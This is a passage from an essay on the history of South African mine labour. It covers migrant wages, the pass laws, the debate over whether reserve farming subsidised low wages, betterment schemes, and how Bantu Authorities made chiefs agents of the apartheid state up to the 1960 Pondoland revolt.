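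Wages then rose rapidly. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed price in 1971, and gold rose from $36 an ounce in 1970 to $613 in 1979. In April 1974 a plane crash killed 74 Malawian miners, and Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, stopped recruitment and called the remaining miners home. The number of Malawians in the mines fell from 108,431 in 1974 to 571 in 1976. Also in April 1974, a coup in Portugal opened the way to Mozambique's independence the following year, and the Chamber feared losing its other main foreign source of workers. Recruitment from Mozambique continued but fell sharply.

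The mines turned to the homelands, above all to Transkei. Glover and Money give these figures:

| Year | Average cash wage (rand a year) | Real wage (1970 = 100) | Migrants from Transkei | Transkei's share of all African migrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 350 | 136 | 51,402 | 15.5% |
| 1974 | 565 | 196 | 53,951 | 16.7% |
| 1975 | 948 | 290 | 85,345 | 21.0% |
| 1977 | 1,235 | 305 | 167,271 | 31.5% |
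| 1980 | 2,037 | 347 | 119,186 | 30.6% |
| 1987 | 6,218 | 403 | 128,513 | 27.0% |

Real wages had already risen by more than a third between 1970 and 1973, before Malawi withdrew its workers. Lucas attributes the first increases to bad publicity about "starvation wages", a belief that better-fed men would work harder, and a wish to keep experienced workers. The higher gold price made these increases affordable. Strikes in Durban in 1973 added to the pressure, and the loss of the Malawians then made it urgent to attract South Africans. These causes are difficult to separate because they came so close together. The diamond mines, which set their own wages, had started raising African pay in 1964 while the real price of diamonds was falling, so an employer could raise wages without a price boom.

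Malawi's withdrawal showed that a government could disrupt the system by refusing to supply workers, but that one supplier could gain little by doing so. When Malawi allowed recruitment again a few years later, far more of its men wanted mine jobs than the mines would take. By 1979 South Africans were queuing for the jobs as well.

### Passes and labour bureaux

In 1970 factories paid Black workers exactly three times as much as gold mines did. The main reason more men did not leave the mines for factories was that the law kept them out of the towns.

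A pass was a document an African had to show to prove he had permission to be or work in a place. Passes were older than the gold mines, but the Natives (Urban Areas) Act of 1923 created a national framework for using them in towns. It let town councils set up separate African districts, register African men's employment contracts and expel people who had no work, though councils applied it unevenly.

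Two laws of 1952 made the system much stricter. One replaced the various passes with a single "reference book", which held a photograph and a record of the owner's employment and taxes. Every African over 16 eventually had to carry one, including women, who had mostly escaped the earlier pass laws. The other law tightened a rule known as section 10 and extended it to towns across the country. An African could not stay in a town for more than 72 hours without meeting one of these conditions:

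- having lived there continuously since birth;
- having worked there for one employer for ten years without a break, or having lived there lawfully for fifteen;
- being the wife, unmarried daughter or under-age son of someone who qualified by birth or long residence, and living with him;
- having a permit from a labour bureau.

Labour bureaux were government employment offices that matched workers with employers and decided who could go where. Under 1968 regulations, a man from a homeland had to register at a bureau there and wait for an employer to ask for workers. His contract could last at most a year, after which he had to go home. Officials treated each trip home as a break in his employment, so he could spend twenty years at the same factory without completing the ten continuous years he needed. South Africa's highest court rejected this interpretation in 1983.

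Police could ask for a reference book at any time, and failing to produce it was an offence. They stopped people in the street and raided houses at night. Special courts often decided cases in a few minutes, and those convicted faced a fine or prison and could then be sent to a homeland. *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population* (Savage, 1984) counted more than 17.25 million arrests or prosecutions since the start of the twentieth century, an average of about 200,000 a year. Many people were presumably caught more than once. Wilson calculated that in the early 1970s police made an arrest every minute, day and night. That is about 525,000 arrests a year, although Daily Maverick gives roughly that number as the total for half a decade.

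Some of those arrested ended up working on farms. Bradford (1990), in *Getting Away with Slavery*, traces the scheme for sending "petty offenders" to farms back to officials who served before the National Party took power, though historians often date the practice to the 1950s. In the 1920s the state already ran a depot at Louis Trichardt, in the northern Transvaal, for migrants caught crossing the border from the north. They could go home or spend a year on a farm for at most 30 shillings a month. Private recruiters' contracts were half as long and paid about twice as much. Officials put the names of approved farmers in a ballot box and drew one whenever workers were available. Many workers deserted, other migrants learned to cross the border elsewhere, and the depot closed in 1933.

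The pass laws also made it easier for the mines to find workers. According to Lucas, a man without section 10 rights had four main choices: hope that a labour bureau would give him a factory job, work on a white farm for less than the mines paid, farm poor land in a homeland, or sign up with a mine recruiter. In the monopsony model, closing off better jobs makes more men willing to accept any given mine wage. Town-dwellers with section 10 rights almost never took mine work, partly because they could lose those rights by moving to a mine.

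The controls benefited some employers more than others. In *Labour Supply in the South African Economy*, Knight (1977) argues that the restrictions split the country into separate labour markets, so that one area could have too few workers while another had too many. Controls on farm workers' movements helped keep farm wages the lowest of all. Factory owners had to hire within their own labour district before they could bring in migrants, and many preferred settled workers with more schooling anyway. The government repealed the pass laws in 1986. By then, according to Overcoming Apartheid, they had become increasingly expensive and ineffective.

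### What migration did to the places men left

Lucas (1987), in *Emigration to South Africa's Mines*, studied five countries between 1946 and 1978 and found that harvests fell at first when men left. Over a longer period, crop yields and cattle herds grew as families invested what the men had earned. Wages on local plantations also rose, which helps to explain why planters in Nyasaland had wanted quotas. These averages do not rule out lasting damage in particular places, and Lesotho, which had once exported maize, was importing food by 1930.

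The effects of migration are hard to measure because places that send many workers usually differ in other ways from places that send few. Dinkelman and Mariotti addressed this by using the locations of Wenela's recruiting stations in Malawi in 1937. Living near a station made it much easier to get a mine job when the quotas ended in 1967, and each extra station in a district was associated with about 1,500 more migrants over the following decade. Dinkelman and Mariotti compared people young enough to attend primary school after 1967 with people who were too old, and checked whether the gap between the two groups was wider in districts with stations.

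Twenty years later, the younger group in districts with recruiting stations had 0.12 to 0.18 more years of schooling than the comparison predicted, an increase of 4.8 to 6.9 per cent on an average of about 2.5 years. Boys and girls gained equally, so it is unlikely that families were preparing their children for mine jobs, which only men could get. School fees for three children cost about 12 per cent of a farm labourer's annual wage, so mine earnings could make a real difference. The effect was largest for children of school age after 1974, when the men came home with their deferred pay. That fits the idea that money mattered, but the return of fathers and older brothers may have helped too.

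The estimate relies on the assumption that schooling in the two sets of districts would have followed similar trends if the mines had not expanded. Station districts already had higher enrolment, at 39 per cent of children aged 10 to 14 compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. The method accounts for a constant difference like this, but not for every way the trends might have diverged.

*Labor Migration, Capital Accumulation, and the Structure of Rural Labor Markets* (Dinkelman, Kumchulesi and Mariotti, 2015) compares districts after Banda recalled the miners following the plane crash. The recall caught men at different points in their contracts, so some districts received much more deferred pay per returning worker than others. Over the next thirty years, more people left farming for shops, construction and other services in the districts that received more pay per worker. The change was strongest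 among women, who had never worked in the mines, so skills learned there cannot explain it. Detailed employment figures do not exist for the years before the 1970s, so the researchers could not check whether these districts were already changing faster. They checked population growth instead and found no sign of it.

Both studies compare Malawian districts that received more mine money with districts that received less, so they do not show whether families would have done better still if the mines had paid competitive wages or let families live together. The results also do not carry over easily to the homelands. Malawi's government made sure that most of its miners' wages came back to the country, and the mines paid it the interest earned on deferred wages. For miners from Transkei, that interest went into a fund that the mining industry and the Native Affairs Department controlled, with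 no African on its board. Glover and Money found that the fund paid for sports stadiums, schools for disabled children and "magnificent" desks for chiefs, but consistently refused to support schools for able-bodied children, who might later have had better choices than mine work.

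## Whether reserve farming subsidised low wages

Harold Wolpe's 1972 essay, in Beinart and Dubow's collection, offers an explanation of how the gold mines could keep African pay flat for half a century without running out of workers. The argument has four steps:

1. Families in the reserves had land to use and shared what they grew among relatives. A man working in Johannesburg kept his claim to a share, and his wife and children lived partly on the same harvest.
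2. Relatives also brought up the children, nursed the sick and kept the old, and they looked after the migrant himself between contracts. Otherwise employers and the state would have had to meet much of this cost.
3. Employers could therefore set wages at what one man needed to live on and leave much of his family's upkeep to the reserve.
4. This worked only while families had land and relatives went on helping one another, so the state had reason to protect the reserves, recognise customary law and support chiefs.

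Mine-owners gave a similar account. In evidence to a commission on mine wages, which reported in 1944, the Chamber of Mines said its members could hire unskilled men for less than other industries paid because the men went home after each contract. If they did not, "the subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear" and the men would tend to settle near the mines, where they would need more money. The Chamber was defending the wages its members paid, so it had a motive to exaggerate how much the reserves supplied. Still, its statement is good evidence that employers counted on reserve farming when they set wages.

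The argument comes down to a subtraction. If a household costs C a year to keep, and reserve farming and relatives supply F of that, the lowest wage that sustains the household is:

w = C − F

Suppose a household needs 100 to live on. If its farming on the reserve provides 40, a wage of 60 is enough. If farming provides only 20, the wage has to rise to 80. If the employer still pays 60, the household has to live on 80 in total.

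Figures for Transkei give some idea of the size of F. Moll (1988), in *No Blade of Grass*, cites an estimate from the same wage commission that migrants' earnings met about two-thirds of an average family's consumption in 1941. The estimate rests on generous assumptions about harvests, so farming probably supplied less than a third, which was useful but well short of what a family needed to live on.

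Many families had no farming to supplement wages. Moll reckons that between 1930 and 1950 about half of Transkei's households owned few animals or none, and that by the 1940s at least a third had no fields. Only about a tenth owned enough stock to be reasonably self-sufficient. Yet the mines did not pay a man more if his family had no land and grew nothing. Up to half of their African workers came from outside South Africa. So wages cannot have depended on the needs of each worker's household, and Wolpe's formula can at best describe the workforce as a whole. Wolpe admitted that there was "virtually no data" on how many migrants' families were growing food, but inferred from the general situation that before about 1920 nearly all of them were.

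### A good farm makes it easier to refuse a job

Employers ordinarily pay what it takes to attract workers, not what the workers need, and a man with a good farm can hold out for more. This follows from the reservation wage in Lewis's model, and it suggests that a bigger harvest should push wages up. Knight describes the reverse case, in which more people crowd into the reserves, average incomes there fall, and competition for jobs is likely to drag down unskilled wages in the rest of the economy. Employers would then have gained from the reserves' poverty, while food grown there would have raised the wages they had to pay.

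The table compares the two ideas using invented numbers. Each household needs 100 a year, and its farm yields twice as much when the man is at home as when he is away.

| Farm | Yield with him away | Yield with him at home | Wage the household needs | Lowest wage he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Middling | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Good | 60 | 120 | 40 | 60 |

A better farm reduces what the household needs from wages but raises the lowest wage for which the man will leave. The family on the good farm could get by if he earned 40, but he would lose 60 by leaving, so he will refuse a job that pays 40. On the poor farm he gains from any job that pays more than 20, even though his family needs 80 and will go hungry on less.

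Wolpe's argument therefore holds only if something stopped families from using their own food supply to bargain for higher wages. The mines weakened that bargaining power by recruiting jointly and agreeing on a maximum wage, and the pass laws removed the rest by keeping men who refused mine work from taking factory jobs instead. Under these controls, food from the reserves could help employers keep wages low without wearing out their workforce. If employers had competed freely for workers who could move freely, the families would have kept the benefit of that food.

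The argument also depends on employers caring whether their workers' families survived. A single mine had little reason to care, since it could always hire men from other families. The Chamber of Mines recruited for the whole industry over many decades and had more reason to think ahead, but it could also recruit abroad, as it did in Malawi. The formula implies that wages should have risen as the reserves grew poorer. For half a century they did not, which suggests that families absorbed the loss. Wolpe cites a 1966 survey which found that, in most reserves, nearly half of all children died before the age of five.

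### Enough to help, too little to live on

Wolpe thought reserve farming was useful to employers only within narrow limits. Families had to grow enough to make low wages bearable, but not so much as to remove "the economic imperatives of migration". In the table, the upper limit is a farm yield of 100 with everybody at home, beyond which nobody has to leave.

Keeping the reserves within those limits was hard. The law restricted the amount of land, the population grew, many able-bodied men were away, and before about 1930 the government spent very little on African farming. The rule of one man, one plot stopped richer Africans from buying out their neighbours, but it could not create new fields for the next generation. In the late 1940s an official commission found that nearly a third of families in the Ciskei had no arable land. In the Ciskei district of Keiskammahoek, 29 per cent of married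 men owned no cattle and 33 per cent owned one to five.

Wolpe concluded that the food subsidy was failing well before the National Party won power in 1948, and he presented apartheid as a response to that failure.

Some of the figures behind this conclusion are weak. *Agricultural production in the African reserves of South Africa, 1918-1969*, a 1980 seminar paper by Simkins, quotes the series on which Wolpe relied. Maize production in the reserves fell from 3.7 million bags in 1934 to 1.2 million in 1936, then recovered to 3.0 million in 1939. Over the same years, sorghum fell from 1.2 million bags to 0.5 million, then recovered to 0.7 million. But the 1936 harvest followed poor rains and locusts in 1935, and the Native Affairs Department described it as one of the poorest the reserves had ever known, so much of the drop was due to weather and locusts. Between 1934 and 1939 maize output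 fell by about a fifth, but five years is too short to establish a trend.

Simkins built a longer series, mainly from the agricultural censuses that began in 1918. He treated farming as virtually the only economic activity inside the reserves and stopped in 1969, when that assumption was no longer reasonable. According to Moll's summary of the results, the reserves already could not feed their residents by 1918. Output per person then held up until the late 1940s or early 1950s, a period of what Simkins called "fragile productivity maintenance", and dropped sharply afterwards.

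If this is right, Wolpe dated the decline of reserve farming much too early. The steepest fall came after apartheid had begun, so it cannot have prompted apartheid. The reserves had also been buying food for thirty years before 1948, so their farming had only partly subsidised wages from early on.

Moll disagrees with Simkins, largely because the two measured different things. Output per person can hold steady while the land wears out, if people plough more of it. By one estimate, Transkei's farmers began cultivating another 60,000 hectares between 1931 and 1943, about a tenth of the area they were already using. Some of the new fields were so steep that oxen and plough fell into the valley below. Moll adjusted the Native Affairs Department's estimates of maize output for the land that the government was adding to the reserves, and found that both total output and output per hectare declined.

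Grain was also the smaller part of reserve farming. Simkins estimated that livestock made up about two-thirds of the value of all production from the 1920s to the 1960s. Transkei's records of cattle dipping, a compulsory treatment against ticks, show the herd growing from 661,000 in 1920 to 1,535,000 in 1930, then falling to 1,360,000 by 1950. This growth may help explain how total output could keep up with population for a while even as each family grew less maize. But the animals' condition worsened. The annual death rate rose from about 5 per cent in the 1920s to 9 per cent between 1936 and 1951. Cattle often reached around 600 pounds in the 1920s, but their average weight was down to 400 pounds in the 1950s. After a dry winter, oxen were sometimes too weak to plough until December, which reduced the next maize harvest.

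All these figures have a large margin of error. Sheila van der Horst wrote in 1942, in a passage quoted by Lipton (1976), that officials had abandoned the census method for most African farming and relied on estimates. An official commission put maize yields in the early 1950s at 2.4 bags a hectare, while Lipton thought 4.2 was more realistic. That gap is wide enough to hide most of the trends in dispute. Simkins and Moll may both be broadly right, since households may have kept up production for a generation by exhausting the soil.

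According to Moll, Knight and Lenta (1980) suggest in *Has Capitalism Underdeveloped the Labour Reserves of South Africa?* that flat or falling farm output could even be a sign of progress if people were leaving the land for more productive work. This happens in most countries as they industrialise, and it is a good reason not to treat a smaller harvest as proof of ruin. But the argument is stronger where workers can choose their jobs and bring their families with them. In South Africa, the extra output belonged to the employer, the pass laws limited the wages a worker could demand for it, and his family usually stayed on the worn-out land.

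Counting the whole harvest as a subsidy to wages also overstates the subsidy, because wages paid for part of the harvest. Migrants sent money home for cattle, which most households needed to plough. If a harvest is worth 40 but the family spends 15 of the man's pay on the farm, the farm saves the employer only 25. Some of this investment was lost. A former chief agricultural officer of Transkei remembered a man of about forty who had bought a cow every year for fifteen years. "I've got my bicycle and one heifer left," the man said, and he took his family to Cape Town to look for work.

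### Betterment

Officials blamed the damage mainly on overstocking and poor farming methods. They responded with "betterment", a programme of reducing herds, fencing pastures and separating fields from houses. A 1939 proclamation set out the procedure. The minister declared a betterment area after consulting its residents. Officials decided how many cattle the land could carry, counted the animals and marked the surplus, which the owners had to slaughter or remove. Anyone who hid stock could lose it, or face a £20 fine or three months in prison.

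Progress was very slow. Transkei had about 800 locations, small administrative units that each had a headman. By 1945 officials had declared 114 of them betterment areas, and had finished culling in only three wards, all in one district. Residents of other locations went to court and argued that nobody had consulted them.

In January 1945 D. L. Smit, the head of the Native Affairs Department, announced a far bigger plan, costing £10 million over twelve years. It would divide the people of the reserves into full-time farmers, who would have the fields and livestock, and workers' families, who would live in rural villages with no land or stock and depend on wages. The department described this as a link between the reserves and the industries it expected to grow after the war.

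This is a problem for Wolpe's argument. If the reserves were meant to make low wages possible by feeding workers' families, it made little sense to plan villages where those families would grow nothing. F would have been close to zero, apart from unpaid care. The department seems to have cared more about keeping families out of the cities than about what they grew. It never carried out the division. In the locations it planned, households that already had land or stock kept their rights, so many migrants went on farming a little.

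The department's budget for soil conservation and related work in the reserves rose from £112,000 in 1946 to £1,385,000 in 1953, but after nine years the Transkei planning committee had covered only 57 locations. Its chairman had estimated in 1951 that the work would take a century. People cut fences at night, left gates open and hid animals when the cullers came. After Transkei's General Council accepted the scheme, more than half its members lost their seats in 1946. Large stock-owners objected because they had the most to lose. Poorer migrants said that the problem was too little land, and that families would not need to put money into cattle if employers paid a living wage. The Chamber of Mines made much the same connection between farming and low pay from the employers' side.

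The Tomlinson Commission, appointed by the government to plan the reserves' development, returned in the mid-1950s to the idea of separating farmers from workers. It proposed farms that would each bring in £60 a year, leaving room for about half the families then on the land. Witnesses had recommended about £120, but farms large enough to earn that would have meant removing four families in five. The commission asked for £104 million over ten years, and the government cut this by almost two-thirds. Wolpe suggests two possible reasons for the cut: families who lost their plots would have moved to the cities with nothing to fall back on, and the remaining farmers might have become strong enough to compete with white ones.

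From 1954 the department used a cheaper and much faster method. Local committees marked out fields, grazing and villages, and postponed fencing and culling. Moll doubts the common view that betterment impoverished households and thinks it probably slowed soil erosion. But it came with very little credit, advice or new technology, so there was no reason to expect better harvests. In 1972 Transkei produced about 2.5 bags of maize a hectare, roughly the same as thirty years earlier. White farmers, who had generous state support, raised their yields from 7 bags a hectare in the 1950s to about 20.

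### Did force replace the subsidy?

Wolpe mainly wanted to explain how segregation turned into apartheid. As the reserves supplied less food, families needed more from wages, and many moved to the towns for good. The urban share of the African population rose from 12.6 per cent in 1911 to 23.7 per cent in 1946. African workers also became more militant. Strikes took up about ten times as much working time in the 1940s as in the 1930s, and in 1946 gold miners held a huge strike.

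In the formula, the wage that families needed was rising from 60 towards 80, and workers had begun to demand it. The government could let pay rise or make it harder for workers to demand more. According to Wolpe, the National Party chose the second option and used force. It made strikes by Africans illegal, tightened the pass laws and gave officials wide powers to move people out of towns. Later it encouraged factories on the borders of the homelands, where employers could pay less. On this view, the homelands of the 1960s still kept labour cheap, but because they could no longer grow enough food, they did it by enforcing a low standard of living.

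Wolpe's own account of 1948 raises a difficulty for the claim that apartheid served capitalism in general. The big English-speaking companies, above all the mines, leaned towards the modest reforms of the defeated United Party, which accepted that many Africans would live permanently in towns. Support for harsher control came from Afrikaner businessmen and from white workers afraid of competition, and white farmers who were short of labour also stood to gain. The employers who had benefited most from migrant labour were therefore not the ones pressing for apartheid. It is easier to believe that apartheid served some employers at the expense of others.

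The wider debate mattered to foreign companies, which could justify staying in South Africa if economic growth was going to wear apartheid away. If growth and apartheid supported each other, the case for sanctions was stronger. Liberal economists said that apartheid held growth back, because it left industry short of skilled workers and most of the population too poor to buy much. In the early 1970s radicals such as Frederick Johnstone could point to the previous decade's growth of 5.7 per cent a year. But manufacturing slowed after 1975 and then stagnated. Beinart and Dubow add that growth in the apartheid years looks less remarkable beside other developing countries than beside Europe, the usual comparison. Both sides were right about particular industries. Gold mines sold their product abroad and did not need their workers as customers, but furniture factories needed theirs.

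Deborah Posel and Doug Hindson have questioned whether apartheid extended migrant labour to the whole economy. Section 10 gave some Africans a right to stay in towns, although Wolpe wrote that the law treated every African there as a temporary resident. Posel and Hindson see a policy of dividing the workforce into settled townspeople and migrants, and Posel stresses that the government never fully controlled who moved where.

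### Whose choices, and whose work?

Many critics think Wolpe's essay is too functionalist, meaning that it explains policies by their usefulness to employers, even though employers can benefit from a policy they never asked for. Wolpe was careful about this distinction when he wrote about the 1913 Land Act, but less so when he called apartheid a "mechanism" for keeping exploitation high. Posel found that the groups allied behind the 1948 election victory wanted different things from apartheid and had no master plan. Saul Dubow emphasises white fears that city life would produce class conflict and racial "degeneration". Such fears could shape the law whether or not they saved employers money.

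Belinda Bozzoli criticises Wolpe's essay for treating the household as a single unit that receives wages and supplies food. Women did much of the farming and caring, and she argues that large-scale migration was possible only because African men had enough authority over women to keep them at home. Beinart and Dubow think this may give too little weight to what the women wanted, since many of them joined protests against government interference in the countryside. On either view, F was largely the product of women's unpaid work, and a husband, father-in-law or chief might have had as much interest in it as a mine-owner.

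Wolpe did recognise that migrants had their own reasons to keep their village ties, because they had no adequate pension, sick pay or unemployment benefit. Moll argued that land rights also had a political effect. A migrant who still had a field and hoped for a herd could think of himself as a farmer temporarily short of money, and was less likely to join a movement of urban workers. The state preserved these rights into the 1960s, even where the land was almost worthless.

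Anthropologists who worked in the villages in the 1970s found that money mostly flowed from wages into farming. *Articulations of kinship and capital in Southern African anthropology* (White 2025) returns to studies by Colin Murray in Lesotho and by Andrew Spiegel in Lesotho and Transkei. The households that farmed most successfully were often those with the best access to wages. A young couple lived on the husband's pay. Over the years they put some of it into fields and animals, and for a time could depend more on farming. When he stopped migrating, the farm usually declined, and the couple needed help from their sons or bridewealth payments from their sons-in-law.

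White does not think this refutes Wolpe, who had already said that the subsidy was collapsing by the 1940s. That is fair, but it limits the original thesis to a fairly short period, when the evidence on household farming is poorest. White would keep the more general idea that employers everywhere pay less because relatives, mostly women, do the unpaid work of raising and looking after workers. He suggests that South Africa's state grants for children and old people now have a similar effect. He gives no wage figures to support this, and the objection to Wolpe applies here too, because a pension that helps to feed a household also makes it easier for its members to turn down bad jobs.

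## How chiefs became agents of the central government

By 1956 the government had abolished Transkei's General Council, which voters had punished for accepting betterment, and was relying on chiefs, whom nobody could vote out, to push the programme through. The change gave chiefs more legal power than they had held since the colonial conquest, but many lost their followers' trust as a result.

### What used to restrain a chief

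Among the Xhosa, Thembu, Mpondo and related peoples, a chief governed with a group of councillors, and every grown man could attend and speak at the public assembly. *Chieftainship in Transkeian Political Development* (Hammond-Tooke, 1964) describes a chief who was supposed to stay silent and dignified while others argued. He might appear only at the end, or let a spokesman announce the outcome. He upheld custom and seldom made new law. If he went against the general view, discontented followers could leave and form their own chiefdom, as many groups did while land was plentiful. These checks had limits, since women had no say in the assembly and a few rulers, such as the Zulu king Shaka, forced rapid change on their people.

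After the conquest, colonial governments saw chiefs as possible leaders of the next war and tried to weaken them. In Transkei, white magistrates ran 26 districts, each with about thirty headmen whom the government paid. Chiefs received a stipend and could still hear civil cases, but anyone who disliked the result could take the case to the magistrate.

This exclusion from government helped chiefs keep a good reputation. Bank and Southall (1996) argue in *Traditional Leaders in South Africa's New Democracy* that it shielded them from blame for unpopular laws. Many people also saw chiefs and communal land tenure as a defence against losing more land.

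But chiefs were already becoming less likely to lose followers. In Pondoland, the senior men of each homestead had once allotted land largely by themselves. By the 1920s and 1930s, vacant plots were scarce, and chiefs and headmen decided who got one. They collected dues from the people they let in, so they gained by admitting as many as would come, even to crowded areas.

### The government as supreme chief

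In 1850 the British colony of Natal made its lieutenant-governor "supreme chief" of the African population, in place of the Zulu king. Under Natal's later code of Zulu law, the supreme chief could appoint and remove chiefs, divide or merge tribes, move people, call up labour and fine a whole community. The courts had no jurisdiction over what he did in this role.

The Native Administration Act of 1927 spread this system to other provinces. When the bill came before the House of Assembly (1927), a former native commissioner complained that it did not expressly name the Governor-General as supreme chief. He said people in the Transvaal had challenged such powers in court because the older law there left their scope vague. The final Act gave the Governor-General the title in Natal, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, though in practice the cabinet exercised his powers. The Governor-General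 could recognise or appoint "any person" as a chief or headman, depose him and define his duties, according to South African History Online's *Land Act, Traditional Authorities and Native Affairs Department (NAD) 1913-1953*. A chief therefore no longer needed a hereditary claim or his people's consent.

The Act also let the government order a tribe or a single person to move. *Act 42 of 1956* made the Governor-General supreme chief in the Cape as well, and allowed removal orders "without prior notice to any person concerned".

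Chiefs got some judicial power in return. The statute, which later governments renamed the *Black Administration Act, 1927* (1927), let the government authorise a chief to settle civil claims under customary law and try certain offences. He could fine an offender up to two head of cattle or £5. People he convicted could appeal to the white native commissioner, and the government could take away a chief's judicial powers at any time.

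Govan Mbeki, a leader of the African National Congress (ANC), grew up in Transkei. His father was a chief to his own people, but the government graded and paid him as a headman, and he later lost the post. Mbeki's book *The Peasants' Revolt* (1964) gives the fullest account of how chiefs ruled in the 1950s. He wrote much of it in hiding and in prison. He was politically involved and had a cause to advance, so his stories about individual chiefs need more caution than the salaries and official statements he quotes.

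### A ladder of councils

The Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 began by abolishing the Natives Representative Council, the only official body that spoke for Africans across the country. The council dated from 1936 and could only advise. Its members called it a "toy telephone" because they talked and nobody seemed to hear. After the African miners' strike of 1946, they adjourned in protest against government policy, and the council never resumed its work.

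The hierarchy of authorities replaced it, with the chief and his councillors at the bottom. Hammond-Tooke found that in Transkei the chief typically chose about six councillors and the native commissioner one or two. Many headmen had no seat, and ordinary men could still attend and listen but could not vote. The Act thus kept the appearance of a chief consulting his councillors but removed most of the people he had been obliged to consult. The minister could depose the chief, and the commissioner could veto a councillor. By 1959 the government had set up 324 tribal authorities, 123 of them in Transkei.

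In 1955 Transkei's General Council voted almost unanimously to accept the new system, which meant abolishing itself. Hammond-Tooke thought the council's chiefs and headmen expected to gain power, and noted that all of them were already on the Native Affairs Department's payroll. The government had justified the change by saying the council did not represent the people, but then took the council's vote as proof of what the people wanted.

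Tribal authorities took over much of the commissioner's daily work. They screened applications for pensions, maintained roads and fences, and sent workers to the labour bureaux. Evans (1997), in *Bureaucracy and Race*, calls the chiefs of this period "administrative factotums of apartheid". He argues that the government made coercion seem normal by building it into routine administration. The government did not have to send police to make residents stay on good terms with the chief's office, because they depended on it for plots, pensions and jobs.

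### What one chief stood to gain

If a chief agreed to let officials fence his area and cull its cattle, he kept his post and could expect a higher stipend, more land and public praise. If he refused, the government could replace him and send him to live hundreds of kilometres away. His followers might hate the scheme, but they could not dismiss him, and few could leave, because land was scarce in the other reserves and influx control kept them out of the towns. Mbeki describes chiefs who accepted these "betterment" schemes without asking anyone, so that residents first heard of them when fencing material arrived.

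The financial rewards for chiefs grew quickly. In 1950 the four most important chiefs in Transkei earned between £324 and £900 a year. By 1963 each of the four paramount chiefs, the senior chiefs of groups of related chiefdoms, received £2,000, while white commissioners earned between £1,440 and £1,620. Kaizer Matanzima, a Thembu chief who supported the government, saw his pay rise from £400 to £1,000 even though he was not a paramount chief.

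Most chiefs earned far less than this, and some made up the difference from the people under them. Opening a case in a chief's court cost at least £1. In an adultery case, the chief could expect a cow from the damages, or £10 to £15, which was more than a month's pay for a chief on £110 a year. Lawyers could not appear in these courts. Attorneys told Mbeki that the courts kept hardly any record of evidence and usually imposed the highest fine allowed. People also paid for permits to cut wood or thatching grass, brew beer or hold an initiation. Some communities had to buy their chief a car, known as a "horse for the chief".

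Some of this began before 1951. By custom, a man thanked a chief for a favour by driving an animal to the chief's homestead afterwards. Hammond-Tooke writes that soon after annexation people began giving the animal before the favour, so a dishonest chief or headman could promise one plot to several applicants and keep what each had given. Tribal authorities greatly increased the opportunities for bribery, and "The Chiefs are killing us" became a common phrase among residents across Transkei. Old people now paid to have their pension applications sent on, and teachers complained that they had to bribe school boards for jobs.

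### Who got the blame

Chiefs now had to enforce policies they had not made. Hammond-Tooke compares them to a factory foreman or a sergeant, who answers to those above for the conduct of those below. Officials wanted a chief to be loyal and progressive, while his people wanted him to defend custom. Chiefs had gained legal authority but lost influence. Those who received death threats, or died, tended to be those who had ruled arbitrarily or backed the administration against their people.

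White officials became less visible. Mbeki thought the government had planned this because the native commissioner had become "too visible and accessible a target". When headmen asked for more pay, Transkei's chief magistrate told them that the money could come only from a tax on their own communities. By 1961 residents owed national taxes and what one official described as "about seventy different kinds" of local rates. The commissioner's court also began to hear appeals against chiefs' judgments. In districts where chiefs had previously had little power, appeals increased, and people were asking a white official to protect them from an African one.

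Unpaid labour caused particular resentment. The minister told Parliament in 1962 that, by using "the services of the community", his department was doing development work at half the expected cost. An earlier government had spent £15,000 on a dam, and a similar one was now being built for £800 to £1,000. Men put up fences without wages, and women cooked for them with their own food. The courts occasionally ruled in favour of people who refused to work. Mbeki cites a 1957 case in which a man successfully appealed against a fine for refusing to join a fencing team, because the order had not come from the headman and the relevant proclamation did not authorise the fence. A properly issued order would presumably have stood.

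The new structure also divided rural people. Delegates to the old councils had met people from other areas and reached common demands, including direct representation in Parliament. Each of the "national units" was now to have its own territorial authority, with no body above it except the white government. The structure created rivalries within these units too. Small groups saw a chance to escape from larger neighbours, who resisted. Officials made the western part of Thembuland a separate region, with Matanzima as its paramount "for purposes of Bantu Authorities only". Sabata Dalindyebo, the Thembu paramount, never accepted this. Hammond-Tooke thought the quarrel over rank largely explained the two men's later political conflict.

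### Revolts in the reserves, 1950 to 1960

The first large clash came in 1950 at Witzieshoek, the small reserve that later became QwaQwa. Officials had ordered people to cull their stock and stop grazing the slopes above white farms, but offered no other land. Residents cut the fences and in 1947 petitioned for an inquiry. The government refused, kept culling, and appointed a commission only in November 1950. In the fighting that followed, 14 Africans and two policemen died. The government banished the old chief, Paulus Mopeli, and other leaders. Mopeli was still in exile 14 years later.

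In May 1956, a tribal meeting in Sekhukhuneland, in the eastern Transvaal, rejected Bantu Authorities and the government's new school system. Officials exiled several leading men and suspended the chief, Moroamoche. He won an appeal in March 1958, but the government deported him to Transkei anyway and put a retired policeman in his place. People refused to pay taxes until Moroamoche came back. Riots broke out in several villages, and police arrested more than 200 people in a single incident. Courts sentenced eleven people to death, including a woman chief, but the state later commuted the sentences to life imprisonment.

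Something similar happened at Marico, near the Bechuanaland border. In 1957 officials told Chief Abraham Moiloa to make the women of his tribe take out passes. He passed on the instruction without urging anyone to obey, and only 76 women did. Three days after the passes arrived, the commissioner deposed him.

In 1939 the government made Botha Sigcau paramount chief of eastern Pondoland, on the Transkei coast, although many Mpondo regarded his half-brother Nelson as the rightful heir. Botha's claim to speak for the Mpondo was therefore already weak when he promoted Bantu Authorities and betterment. At a meeting in 1953 a man named Mngqingo turned his backside to him, and the crowd booed the chief and the officials. Botha slipped away in 1957 when thousands of people in the Bizana district demanded to know whether he was head of the Mpondo or the "boot-licker" of Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister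 responsible for African affairs.

By March 1960 opponents were holding illegal meetings on hilltops, which gave the movement its name, *Intaba* (the Mountain). The Mountain Committee led it in Bizana, and visitors carried its message to other districts. It asked the magistrate to come and hear complaints, but he refused. Supporters drove out suspected informers and burned 27 homesteads between March and June. The movement also set up its own courts, which charged no fee, and an appeal court at its headquarters on Ndlovu Hill.

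On 6 June police attacked a meeting near Ngquza Hill. Aircraft dropped tear gas. The crowd raised a white flag, but police came out of the bushes and opened fire, killing 11 men. The magistrate at the inquest called the shooting "unjustified and excessive, even reckless".

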